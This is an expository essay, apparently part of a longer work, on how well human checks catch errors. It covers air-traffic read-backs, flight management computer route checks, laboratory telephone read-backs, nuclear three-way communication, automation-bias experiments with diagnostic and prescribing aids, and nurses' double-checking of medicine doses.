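The read-back did not show that 180 was the right heading. The pilot usually has no other source for the instruction, so a correct read-back of a wrong heading sounds the same as a correct read-back of the right one. The controller hears the instruction again and may notice a slip of the tongue. But a controller who has confused two aircraft on the radar will hear the instruction they meant to give.

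Cardosi, Brett and Han (1996), in *An Analysis of TRACON (Terminal Radar Approach Control) Controller-Pilot Voice Communications*, describe a controller who gave flight 51 a speed restriction meant for flight 1751 of the same airline, which was on the same frequency. The pilot could have read it back correctly, but instead asked whether it was for flight 51. The controller then gave it to the right aircraft.

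A pilot also reads an instruction back before acting on it, so a correct read-back doesn't prove that the pilot carried it out correctly. On one of the same tapes, a pilot read back a new radio frequency correctly, dialled a different one, and had to call back to ask for the correct one again.

### How often controllers miss a wrong read-back

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sponsored both studies. Former controllers and pilots listened to recorded radio traffic and transcribed every read-back that differed from what the controller had said. The 1993 study covered en route controllers, who handle aircraft between airports, and the 1996 study covered approach controllers, who handle arrivals and departures. *Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) uses newer recordings, made at Kansas City's en route centre in June 2016.

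| Sample | Recordings | Clearances | Wrong read-backs | Wrong read-backs the controller missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| En route, eight US centres (1993) | 47 hours | 3,576 | 27 | 3 (11%) |
| Approach control, eight US facilities (1996) | 48 hours | 9,409 | 81 | 32 (40%) |
| En route, Kansas City (2016) | 10 hours | 1,169 | 9 | 2 (22%) |

*The Kansas City figure counts each instruction separately. The older studies count messages, which may contain several instructions.*

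Pilots made mistakes in fewer than 1 per cent of clearances in all three samples. Across the samples combined, roughly one clearance in 400 ended with a wrong read-back that the controller did not correct. The percentages in the last column are uncertain for the en route samples, because one more missed error would have raised the 1993 figure from 11 to 15 per cent and the Kansas City figure from 22 to 33 per cent.

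In the approach-control sample, controllers missed 16 of the 29 wrong headings, but only 3 of the 14 wrong altitudes and 5 of the 21 wrong frequencies. Cardosi and colleagues suggest that controllers catch wrong altitudes and frequencies more often because they routinely assign the same ones. If so, controllers are partly checking whether a read-back is plausible.

In one of the misses, a pilot told to fly heading 310 and slow to 210 knots read back 310 as the speed and 210 as the heading. In another, the controller asked for 200 knots and gave an altimeter setting of 29.97. The pilot read back 300 knots and 29.77, and the controller corrected only the altimeter setting, which came last. Cardosi points out that a controller may already be thinking about the next clearance, and that people tend to hear what they expect to hear.

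In the approach-control sample, pilots repeated the whole message 60 per cent of the time and part of it 26 per cent of the time. Another 5 per cent of replies were a bare acknowledgement such as "roger", which left the controller no read-back to check. Long messages, with four or more pieces of information, accounted for 26 per cent of read-backs but 51 per cent of the wrong ones.

Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, reviewed this research for MITRE, which does research for the FAA. They cite one study of approach control with far worse results. In that study, 6 per cent of read-backs contained an error, and controllers missed 92 per cent of the errors. A difference in method may explain the gap, since the counts depend on what an analyst calls an error. In one exchange that the MITRE team examined from Kennedy airport in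 New York, the controller told a pilot to turn right onto a taxiway, and the read-back left out the turn. The controller didn't correct this, perhaps because there was only one sensible way to go.

Few missed errors do any harm. A pilot who misspeaks during the read-back may still fly the correct clearance. The MITRE team attributed 129 runway incursions (cases of an unauthorised aircraft on a runway) over six years to read-back errors, or about one for every 163,000 errors that controllers missed. But this estimate assumes an error every hour, day and night, on each of about 1,000 tower frequencies. Many towers are quiet at night, so there are probably fewer errors than the estimate assumes, each more likely to cause an incursion.

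The team proposes software that would transcribe both sides of the conversation and alert the controller if they differ. It could catch many of the errors that controllers miss, if it can recognise pilots' speech well enough. But like the controller, it would compare the message sent with the message received. If flight 51 correctly read back an instruction meant for flight 1751, the software would not alert the controller.

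### Clearances by data link

Controllers can also send clearances as text, through a system called controller-pilot data link communications. The pilot reads the message on a screen, replies by pressing a button, and can reread the message later. In some aircraft, the pilot can load the clearance directly into the aircraft's systems instead of typing it.

A written message removes mishearing and most of the burden on memory. Lennertz and colleagues expected this to help particularly with frequency changes, which made up half of the instructions in the Kansas City recordings and caused eight of the nine wrong read-backs. The message also goes to only one aircraft, so no other crew can accept it by mistake. On the approach-control tapes, there were 79 cases in which the pilot answered with a different call sign from the one the controller had used, and about half of these discrepancies went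 uncorrected.

With data link, the controller can still send the wrong clearance, or send it to the wrong aircraft, and the pilot can misread it. Lennertz and colleagues also summarise an earlier review of reports of lost radio contact at Kansas City. Controllers failed to issue the frequency change in 22 per cent of the cases and issued the wrong frequency in 14 per cent, though the reports may not be representative. Data link delivers a wrong frequency exactly as the controller sent it. If the aircraft loads it automatically, the pilot doesn't have to read or type the digits, and so loses a chance to notice that the frequency looks wrong.

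### From the clearance to the flight management computer

When a crew receives a new route, one pilot enters it into the flight management computer, which holds it as a provisional route. The map shows this route separately from the active one. The other pilot compares it with the clearance before they activate it. How much the second pilot catches depends on whether they compare the names of the waypoints or the positions those names stand for.

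Over land, most waypoints have names or codes, and the FMC looks up their positions in a database. Over the ocean, controllers often define the route by latitude and longitude, such as 55° north, 20° west. The crew types in the coordinates, and the FMC creates a waypoint with a short label. On some displays, the label has room for only whole degrees.

Suppose a controller clears a flight through 55°30′ north, 20° west, and the pilot enters 55°00′ north by mistake. The map label may read N55W020 for either position, so a colleague who compares it with the clearance sees 55 and 20 and may miss the error. A minute of latitude is one nautical mile, so the aircraft will fly 30 nautical miles south of its cleared position, where there may be other traffic.

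Two further checks can expose the mistake. The crew can open the page that shows the full coordinates and compare every digit with the clearance, as crews do on ocean crossings. They can also compare the length of each leg with the flight plan. If the next waypoint is 57° north, 30° west, the leg should be about 345 nautical miles, but the FMC will show about 356. The distance check is less reliable, because a different mistake might change the distance by only a mile or two.

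### The wrong beacon at Cali

On 20 December 1995, an American Airlines Boeing 757 flying from Miami to Cali, Colombia, crashed into a mountain, killing most of the 163 people on board. *Flight Crew Computer Errors (FMS, EFB) Case Studies* (2011), a training document from IATA, the airlines' trade association, draws its account of the accident from the Colombian investigation.

The flight was almost two hours late. The controller cleared it to Cali and asked the crew to report when they passed a radio beacon on the way. The captain took this to mean he could fly straight to the beacon at Cali, and entered that in the FMC, which deleted all the waypoints in between. The controller then offered an approach from the north to a different runway. The crew accepted, which left them little time to prepare.

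The captain next asked to fly direct to Rozo, a beacon near that runway, and wrongly believed that the controller had agreed. The chart gave its identifier as R, so he entered R. But Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, had the same identifier, and the FMC offered Romeo. To get Rozo, he would have had to type ROZO. The aircraft turned about 90 degrees left and flew east for a minute before the pilots noticed and turned back, still descending. They were now in cloud, with high ground between them and the approach path, and the ground proximity warning came too late.

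A read-back could not have revealed the wrong beacon, because the name Rozo was correct on the radio and the substitution took place in the FMC's database. Checking the position stored for the letter would have revealed it, because Romeo was a long way to the east and its distance and bearing made no sense for a beacon near the runway ahead. The controller had no approach radar and could not see the turn.

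The wrong entry was only part of the cause. The pilots discovered it within about a minute, and IATA argues that they should have climbed to a safe altitude as soon as they knew they were lost. The first error IATA lists is that they accepted the new runway without asking for time to prepare. The crew also had an earlier sign that they had misunderstood the controller, since it made little sense to clear them straight to Cali and then ask for a report from a point on the way.

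### One digit over the North Atlantic

Before a Boeing 777 flight from the Middle East to the United States on 23 December 2006, the four-pilot crew loaded the planned route into the flight management computer by data link and compared its waypoints with the printed flight plan. They noticed an odd kink over the Atlantic but found that it matched the printed plan. Both versions came from the same flight plan, so the comparison could not show whether the controllers would accept the route.

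Several hours later, two relief pilots were at the controls when the ocean clearance arrived on the cockpit printer. It sent them through 56° north at 20° west, while the flight plan and the FMC had 55° north. The clearance carried a note that the route had been amended. The pilots compared the clearance with the flight plan but overlooked the note and the changed digit, and they did not update the FMC.

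The FMC automatically reported the aircraft's next waypoint to air traffic control, where a computer found that it did not match the clearance and alerted the controller. The controller asked the crew to confirm their position at 20° west, and they answered 55° north. The reply accurately gave what the FMC held, but the question did not prompt them to check the clearance. IATA notes that the controller did not tell them about the mismatch, and that they might have checked the route again if he had.

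The crew then asked to fly straight to the next waypoint to avoid the kink, and the controller agreed. By the time the aircraft turned, it was about 23 nautical miles south of its cleared route, just under the 25 miles that counted as a gross navigation error.

The alert worked because it compared the route in the aircraft with the clearance held on the ground, without using the flight plan. The table compares the alert with the two ways of sending a clearance.

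| Fault | Voice read-back | Data-link message | Automatic comparison of the aircraft's route with the clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller issues the wrong clearance | Rarely detects it | Does not detect it | Does not detect it |
| Pilot mishears or misreads the clearance | Detects it if the controller notices | Rules out mishearing, not misreading | Detects it once the wrong route is in the FMC |
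| Crew enters a different position | Does not detect it | Does not detect it, but automatic loading can prevent it | Detects it |

### Laboratory results by telephone

A hospital laboratory that finds a dangerously abnormal result may telephone the ward or the doctor. *Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information* (Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues, 2004) describes a test of the read-back, a practice borrowed from aviation, at three US health care organisations. Laboratory staff asked whoever took the call to repeat the message. In 822 calls, they found and corrected 29 errors (3.5 per cent). Calls to physicians had the highest error rate, with 6 errors in 95 calls.

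Asking for the read-back and listening to it took an average of 12.8 seconds per call. That is just under three hours for all the calls, or about six minutes for each error corrected, which is time well spent if even a few of the errors would have led to the wrong treatment. The 29 errors are only those the read-back exposed, so we can't tell from them what share of all errors it caught. The tape studies can measure that share because analysts listened to the recordings afterwards.

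The read-back starts after the laboratory has a result, but many errors happen earlier. *Analysis and actions after laboratory errors in a Chinese university hospital* traces most of that hospital's laboratory errors to the steps before the analysis, mainly sample collection. If a nurse labels a tube with the wrong patient's name, the laboratory can still measure the blood accurately and telephone the result, and the ward can repeat it word for word.

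The laboratory can also report the wrong result. *In the Eye of the Storm*, an account of one teaching hospital's work during the COVID-19 pandemic, describes a patient whose positive test did not fit the clinical picture. The hospital had performed about 320 tests by then. Staff reviewed all the reported results and found five negative ones that the laboratory had reported as positive. A read-back would have confirmed the word "positive" each time. The hospital found the errors because doctors checked the plausibility of one result against what they knew of the patient.

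Read-back also doesn't help if nobody calls. In most of the incidents in the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory where clinicians had to find out critical results for themselves, the laboratory had not reported the result at all. In others, the laboratory had called the wrong doctor or the wrong number, or the person who answered had not read the result back. Some laboratories do not ask for a read-back. *Critical values notification*, a survey of Nigerian laboratories in late 2015, found that 9 of the 38 laboratories that telephoned critical results had a read-back policy.

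### Three-part communication in nuclear control rooms

Nuclear operators use a similar loop, called three-part or three-way communication. A supervisor orders an operator to close a valve, the operator repeats the order, and the supervisor confirms it. When the supervisor asks a question, the operator answers, and the supervisor repeats the answer to show they understood it.

In *The effect of communication quality on team performance*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020) analysed video of nine teams of Korean operators training in a full simulator. The teams had to deal with a ruptured tube in a steam generator, which can release radioactive material. The supervisor worked through an emergency procedure, asking about the state of the plant and giving orders. Three-way exchanges are recommended in an emergency, but they made up only 18 per cent of the communication. In 55 per cent of cases the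 exchange stopped after the operator's reply. In another 23 per cent the supervisor checked the plant's state on a screen without asking anyone, and the rest were one-way statements.

Teams that used more three-way communication committed fewer unsafe acts (errors that could harm the plant's safety) per procedure step. The evidence is modest because it comes from nine teams in one scenario, and careful teams may both communicate more fully and make fewer mistakes. The researchers also point out that few of the steps that went wrong involved three-way communication, but the teams seldom used it, so this would be true even if the practice made no difference.

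In one of their examples, a supervisor asked whether the control rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, were fully inserted. The operator said yes, but three were not. The supervisor moved on, and the team skipped a step that called for injecting boric acid to make sure the reactor stayed shut down. Kim and colleagues class this as a two-way exchange. If the supervisor had replied "OK, fully inserted", the exchange would have been three-way, and the operator might have looked again. But the supervisor would still have been repeating a wrong answer. One team did commit an unsafe act after a three-way exchange, and the researchers suspect that the confirmation was habitual.

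In a digital control room, the supervisor can also look up the rod positions directly. This checks the input behind the operator's answer, and it would have shown the three rods that had not gone in. It is faster than a three-way exchange, which is probably why the teams used it more often. But if the supervisor relies on it alone, the operator has no chance to notice when the supervisor misreads the screen.

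## Do people look at the raw data once a machine has given an answer?

Reviewers sometimes accept a machine's answer without opening the underlying data, even when it is one click away. To measure how often this happens, psychologists put people in a simulation with an automated aid that is usually right, record which data they open, and then make the aid give a wrong answer. Most of these aids are alarms, diagnostic programs and prescription alerts, which were in use long before language models.

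### Wrong cues in flight simulators

In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues studied what people do when a cockpit aid is wrong and the other instruments could reveal the error. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. The people without the computer did better than those whose computer was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the volunteers were 80 students, and those who relied on the instruments alone had a far higher response rate.

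*Automation*, which reports the same kind of comparison, attributes at least the missed events to the aid, because people without one faced exactly the same events. But it also found that the aid modestly improved performance when it made no error.

Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier and colleagues put pilots of aircraft with computerised displays through scenarios in which the automation gave wrong advice or failed to report a problem. Making some of the pilots accountable for their performance made no significant difference. But the researchers noticed afterwards that pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation against other cues, and less likely to make errors. This is a correlation, and careful pilots may be more inclined to describe themselves as accountable. When the pilots explained their decisions, they also tended to "remember"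 expected cues that had not been there.

The way an aid presents its answer can also matter. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) recount in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots with two aids for dealing with ice. One identified whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right. When the aids were wrong, pilots who had them did worse than pilots with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The drop was larger with the aid that recommended a response.

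An instrument panel is always in view, so researchers cannot tell from a record of the pilot's actions whether the pilot looked at a particular dial. They need a different set-up to measure that.

### How the Berlin simulation records each look

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology used AutoCAMS, a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. Its five subsystems normally control the cabin's oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity automatically. Occasionally a valve blocks, leaks or sticks open, or a sensor fails. A red alarm then comes on, and the operator has to identify the failed part and order the right repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator keeps the cabin within its limits by hand. If the operator orders the wrong repair, the alarm stays on and the manual work continues.

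An automated aid displays a diagnosis with the alarm. In its most automated version, the operator only has to confirm the diagnosis, and the aid does the rest. Before confirming, the operator can open the tank levels, the gas flow rates and a graph of recent values for each subsystem. Each reading appears only when the operator clicks on it and is hidden again after ten seconds, so the click log records which readings the operator opened.

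Each fault has its own symptoms, so for most faults two to four readings are enough to confirm or reject the diagnosis. In one test, the aid named a fault that would have left the nitrogen flow at its standard level. The actual flow was much lower, so anyone who opened that reading and paid attention to it could tell the diagnosis was wrong. The hardest faults can produce the same readings as another fault, so the operator has to make two adjustments to the system and watch their effect.

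Operators also have two side tasks. They record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at random about twice a minute.

For each fault, the researchers listed the readings a person needs in order to verify the diagnosis beyond doubt. Verification information sampling is the share of that list which the operator opened:

needed readings opened ÷ needed readings.

The score is the percentage of needed readings that the operator opens between the alarm and the first repair order. An operator who opens three of the four readings needed for a diagnosis scores 75 per cent, and opening other readings adds nothing. For the hardest faults, the two adjustments also count as needed steps, so an operator who opens both readings but makes neither adjustment scores 50 per cent.

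The score measures clicks. An operator who opens all four readings without thinking about them scores 100 per cent.

### One early failure and one late one

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested 88 engineering students on this simulation. The students first practised diagnosing faults without the aid for about four hours and had to pass a test. The researchers then introduced the aid, told the students it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them always to cross-check a diagnosis before confirming it.

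The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. It was then right 5 times for some of them and 20 times for others, before giving a wrong diagnosis at the end. The other half had the same sessions without the early failure, so the wrong diagnosis at the end was the first they saw.

In the longer sessions, when the aid was right, students who had experienced an early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the needed readings, compared with 92.0 per cent for those who had not. The table shows how many students in each group followed the wrong diagnosis at the end.

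| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Early failure | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

*Students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, from Reichenbach and colleagues.*

The difference between 20.4 and 4.5 per cent is statistically significant, but nearly all of it comes from the short sessions. In the long sessions, where the researchers compared how much people checked, 3 students who had no early failure and 2 who had one accepted the wrong diagnosis. So the experiment does not show that opening 97 per cent of the readings instead of 92 per cent prevented the errors. The effect of an early failure may also wear off, although two errors are too few to tell.

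The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly while the aid was right. They did not check less as their trust returned. A reviewer's stated confidence in a system may therefore be a poor guide to how much that reviewer checks.

Reichenbach and colleagues stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided about the last diagnosis, and asked which readings the student had opened and what those readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, 6 had not opened all the needed readings. The other 5 had opened them all, but four of these could not correctly report what they had seen, and three of the four said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid and accepted its diagnosis anyway, but could not give a clear reason.

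The three students who misreported the nitrogen flow gave the value it would have had if the aid had been right. Like the pilots who remembered cues that were not there, they seem to have filled in what the machine's answer led them to expect. A reviewer who sincerely recalls checking a figure and finding it normal may therefore be wrong about the figure.

Among the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only 4 could not recall all the readings they had checked.

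### Other runs of the same simulation

Manzey and colleagues report that the share of people who accepted a wrong diagnosis ranged from 21 to 75 per cent across two Berlin experiments from 2008. The higher figure comes from *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), which analysed data from 23 students. Seventeen of them, or 74 per cent, accepted a wrong diagnosis at the end of a 100-minute session. About a fifth of those 17 had opened all the relevant readings, and the rest had not.

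In that experiment, the students opened an average of 60 per cent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, when the aid was right each time. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 per cent, and those who accepted it had opened 49 per cent. Habitual checking was associated with catching the error, although students who understood the system better may have both checked more and noticed more. The 60 per cent is not directly comparable with the 92 and 97 per cent from 2010, because "relevant" readings can include some that are useful but not strictly needed.

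Manzey and colleagues report two experiments, but the second is the same 2010 study of 88 students. The first had 56 students in four equal groups. One group had no aid, one had an aid that gave a diagnosis, one had an aid that also listed what to do, and one had an aid that also carried out those steps once the student confirmed. In the three middle blocks of the session, the students with aids correctly diagnosed nearly 100 per cent of the ordinary faults, compared with 91 per cent for those without.

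Near the end of these blocks, the aid gave its only wrong diagnosis. Of the 42 students with an aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified the fault correctly. The type of aid did not significantly affect how many accepted it. Eleven of the 18 who accepted it had opened every reading they needed.

Students who caught the error and students who missed it spent about the same time on each reading while the aid was right. When it was wrong, those who caught the error slowed down and the others did not. The slowdown looks like a response to noticing the conflict, since the two groups had kept a similar pace until then. If so, making people keep a reading open for a minimum time would not necessarily make them notice more errors.

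### Prescribing with a wrong alert

Doctors who prescribe on a computer often see alerts about dangerous doses or combinations of drugs. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested the effect of wrong alerts on 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student worked through nine invented cases on a simulated prescribing system. Each case had a short patient history and a list of three or eight medicines to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient and had to be left out.

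In a third of the cases the system gave no alerts, and the students knew it. In another third it correctly warned of the dangerous medicine. In the rest it failed to warn of the dangerous medicine and gave a false alert for a safe one. The system always included a standard Australian drug reference with enough information to settle every case. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always check them against the reference, and that they should follow the reference if the two disagreed.

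| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out a particular safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

*Share of cases, from Lyell and colleagues (2017). With wrong alerts, the safe medicine is the one that triggered the false alert.*

Correct alerts helped the students far more than the drug reference alone did. The alerts in this experiment would still have reduced dangerous prescriptions overall as long as they missed fewer than about 59 per cent of them. That estimate assumes the rates in the table stay fixed and leaves out the harm from withholding safe medicines. Students might also trust the alerts less if they failed that often.

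Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, reanalyzed the same students' logs to see which pages of the drug reference each student had opened. They excluded cases in which a calculation task had interrupted a student reading the reference, which left 240 cases of each kind.

Without alerts, students opened the page for the dangerous medicine in 47.1 per cent of cases. With correct alerts they did so in 44.2 per cent, which is not significantly different. When the system failed to warn them, the figure fell to 15.4 per cent, but in the same cases they opened the page for the safe medicine that had triggered the false alert 48.9 per cent of the time, about three times as often. Alerts therefore affect which inputs people check as well as what they decide, and when a system misses a danger, people also lose a prompt to look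 for it.

Opening the page reduced errors but did not prevent them. When the system gave a false alert about a safe medicine, students left the medicine out 45.9 per cent of the time if they had opened its page and 82.8 per cent of the time if they had not. By coincidence, the figures are the same for prescribing the dangerous medicine when the system gave no warning.

Students who opened the right page still prescribed the dangerous medicine in 35.4 per cent of the cases without alerts. The rate was 45.9 per cent when a warning was missing, but the difference could be chance, since students opened the right page in only 37 of those cases. Much of the failure after opening the page probably has nothing to do with the machine. A student may misread an entry, or fail to connect a warning about kidney disease with a test result in the patient's history.

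The logs also allow an estimate of how much of the damage came from opening fewer pages. The students prescribed the dangerous medicine in 47 per cent of these cases without alerts and 77 per cent with wrong ones, a rise of 30 percentage points. If the only change had been that fewer students opened the right page, the rise would have been between 7 and 12 points, depending on the error rates used. Most of the rest came from students who did not open the page in either situation. Without alerts, such students still avoided the dangerous medicine 42.5 per cent of the time, presumably because they recognised the problem themselves or found it on another page. With a faulty system, they avoided it 17.2 per cent of the time. The estimate is crude, because the students who opened pages may have differed from those who did not, but it suggests that the missing alert also made students less likely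 to use what they already knew.

### Three ways to accept a wrong answer

Of the people in these experiments who accepted wrong answers, some never opened the data, some opened it without taking it in, and at least one saw the conflict and sided with the machine. The table divides the errors by whether the person had opened everything needed to catch them.

| Experiment | Accepted the wrong answer | Had not opened everything needed | Had opened everything needed |
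|---|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | 17 of 23 students | About four fifths | About a fifth |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | 11 of 88 students | 6 | 5 |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | 18 of 42 students | 7 | 11 |
| Lyell and colleagues (2019), false alerts | 147 of 227 cases | 96 | 51 |

*For the prescribing cases, "everything needed" means the reference page for the medicine that triggered the false alert.*

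A hospital or an airline can require staff to open the underlying data before they sign off, and can easily enforce the rule by logging whether they do. In the prescribing experiment, if every student had opened the page and made errors at the same rate as those who chose to open it, they would have obeyed about 46 per cent of the false alerts instead of 65 per cent. That estimate is probably optimistic, because someone who opens a page only to satisfy a rule may read it less carefully than someone who chose to look.

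Reviewers who **open the data without taking it in** still satisfy a rule that requires them to open it. The four Berlin students who did this would appear in the log as thorough reviewers. Manzey and colleagues compare the effect to "inattentional blindness", in which people look straight at something and do not notice it. They point to a simulator study in which pilots looked at the display of their autopilot's mode and still got the mode wrong. To detect this failure, an organisation would have to ask reviewers what the reading was, as the Berlin researchers did when they stopped the simulation.

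**Seeing the conflict and still accepting the machine's answer** is also compatible with the rule. Only one student clearly did this in the 2010 experiment, and the prescribing logs cannot be used to distinguish such students from those who misread the page. At Milan, the instructor also read out the message that the speeds were unavailable and then decided to proceed. Looking more would not help in such cases. The reviewer needs to know which source takes priority and what to do when the two disagree. But the medical students had been told that the reference took priority, so such an instruction does not prevent every error made after opening the page.

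### Experience, warnings and responsibility

Warnings alone were not enough to make people check carefully. Every participant in the Berlin and prescribing experiments was told that the aid could be wrong, but many still accepted its errors. Experiencing a failure of the aid seems to work better, but the benefit is narrow.

Bahner and colleagues had the aid miss two out of ten faults during some students' training, and told the other students only that failures were possible. In the later session, the students who had experienced missed alarms looked at the system more often while it appeared to be healthy. When the aid first missed a fault, 18 per cent of them failed to notice in time, compared with 80 per cent of the others. The groups were about equal on the second missed fault, after the others had learned from the first.

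The missed alarms did not make the students more careful about diagnoses. Both groups opened about the same share of the readings and accepted the wrong diagnosis about equally often. In an earlier experiment that Bahner and colleagues summarise, students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor the system more closely when no alarm was on. In each experiment, students learned to distrust the part of the aid that they had seen fail. Similarly, a nurse who has seen a pump fail to sound an alarm may be no more likely to check its displayed rate. Training that uses planted errors would therefore need to include each type of error that matters.

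*Check the box!* describes an experiment on software that helps to select job applicants. One group was told that the system could make errors, another that they were responsible for the decision, and a control group was told neither. On the first task, the group warned of errors clicked an average of 22 times on one set of detailed pages, compared with 12 in the control group and 15 in the responsibility group. But the warned group also spent about half as long as the control group on a less detailed level, and people within each group differed widely. The responsibility group's result is at least consistent with the finding on pilots, for whom being made accountable had no significant effect. This matters for sign-off because organisations may expect the signature itself to make people check more carefully.

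Lyell and colleagues (2017) list training about automation bias, prompts to verify and experience of failures among the measures that have had little success in reducing the bias. The Berlin results are more encouraging about experience of failures, although the researchers measured the largest effects within hours of the failure.

### How far the laboratory results carry

Most participants were students, and they differed in how well they knew the task. The Berlin students had passed a test, and in the 2012 experiment nearly all of those without an aid diagnosed the critical fault correctly, so the students clearly could have caught the error. The medical students prescribed the dangerous medicine almost half the time when they had no alerts, and most rated their knowledge of medicines as only fair. An experienced doctor would recognise more dangers without opening anything. The studies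 of pilots show that experience does not remove the problem, but they don't show how much experience reduces it.

The researchers also chose how often the aids failed. In the 2010 experiment, one diagnosis in 6 or one in 21 was wrong for students who had no early failure. In the prescribing experiment, a third of the cases had faulty alerts, and every case contained a dangerous medicine. Most working systems fail less often, and Lyell and colleagues cite research in which more reliable automation led to more automation bias. If so, people at work would check less than people in a laboratory. They would also have months or years to get used to a machine that is right, while Manzey and colleagues had only a few hours to create that experience. But a mistake in the laboratory harms nobody, and real consequences might make people more careful. The error rates in these experiments therefore cannot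 be assumed to apply to a ward or a flight deck. The comparisons between groups are more useful, since all the groups worked under the same artificial conditions.

The high checking rates in Berlin should also be interpreted with care. Students opened 92 per cent of the needed readings, but they had learned exactly which ones to open, each was one click away, and the researchers had told them always to check. Checking takes far more effort for a reviewer who has to find a paper file or telephone another department. Even in the simulation, students saved effort. In the first 2012 experiment, they gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but still opened about 93 per cent of the essential ones. That is arguably sensible, since the essential readings are enough to verify the diagnosis.

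### Too many tasks, or too much work to verify?

Researchers disagree about what makes people stop checking. According to Lyell and colleagues (2017), the prevailing view in human factors research is that automation bias occurs only when people do several tasks at once, because they then check less while their attention is needed elsewhere. But in a review, Lyell and Coiera found the bias in some single-task experiments. They proposed that the effect depends on how complex it is to verify the automation, and that a second task matters because its complexity adds to the total.

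The prescribing experiment is evidence against the strict version of the multitasking explanation. The students had only one task and no imposed time limit, but they still made many more errors when the alerts were wrong. Interruptions did not change the error rates.

Evidence for the effort explanation is mixed. In the first 2012 experiment, students completed 97.6 per cent of the needed steps for faults that took two readings to verify, 93.1 per cent for those that took three or four, and 91.1 per cent for those that also required adjustments. Students with the most highly automated aid cut back their checking most on the hardest faults, usually by opening the readings but skipping the adjustments. They were also the quickest to order a repair. In an earlier version of the simulation, by contrast, operators spent more time cross-checking when the aid acted by itself after a fixed interval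 unless they vetoed it. Confirming quickly gained them nothing, because the aid waited anyway. But the aid also gave them a set period for checking, so the experiment could not separate the effect of automation from the effect of time.

The prescribing experiment gave less support. Students spent 19.5 per cent of their time on the drug reference when they had eight medicines to prescribe, compared with 33.6 per cent when they had three, but wrong alerts were no more likely to lead them into errors. The longer list may have been a weak test, because it added medicines to check without making any one of them harder to verify, and students without alerts did about equally well on both lists.

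The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right. If divided attention is the main cause, reviewers need time without other duties, but if the main cause is the effort of verifying, putting the needed inputs beside the answer will help more. The Berlin students always had side tasks and the medical students never had a continuous one, so neither experiment can show which cause matters more. A better test would use the same diagnosis throughout and separately vary the number of steps needed to verify it and the number of other tasks.

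## Does a second signature add a check in hospitals and banks?

In most experiments on automated aids, one person had to catch the machine's error alone. Hospitals and banks often require two or three people to approve a dose or a payment. How much the extra approvals help depends on what the second person looks at and whether the first person has already told them the answer.

### Two nurses and one dose

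Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent double check, each nurse checks without knowing the other's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse tells the second some of the details, and the second confirms them. Both methods leave the same two signatures on the chart.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies of how closely nurses follow double-checking rules and how hospitals try to improve compliance. One, by Westbrook and colleagues, took place at a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016. Trained observers followed 298 nurses on nine wards as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded what each child received and how the second nurse checked it, but did not see the patients' charts. A reviewer who did not know how the nurses had checked each dose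 then compared the records with the charts to find errors.

Hospital policy required a double check for 3,563 of the doses. The policy included instructions for the nurses to work independently, a warning not to share details beforehand, and a flow chart of who does what.

| What the nurses did | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
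| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

*Doses for which the policy required a double check, from Westbrook and colleagues.*

The nurses therefore followed the rule requiring two people but almost never the rule requiring independence. There were 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates are high partly because the researchers counted every departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except in timing. After the researchers adjusted for differences between nurses, patients and wards, the odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double check, but the plausible range ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The study therefore found no clear benefit from primed checks. The observers saw only 43 independent checks among 5,140 doses, too few to assess whether those checks help.

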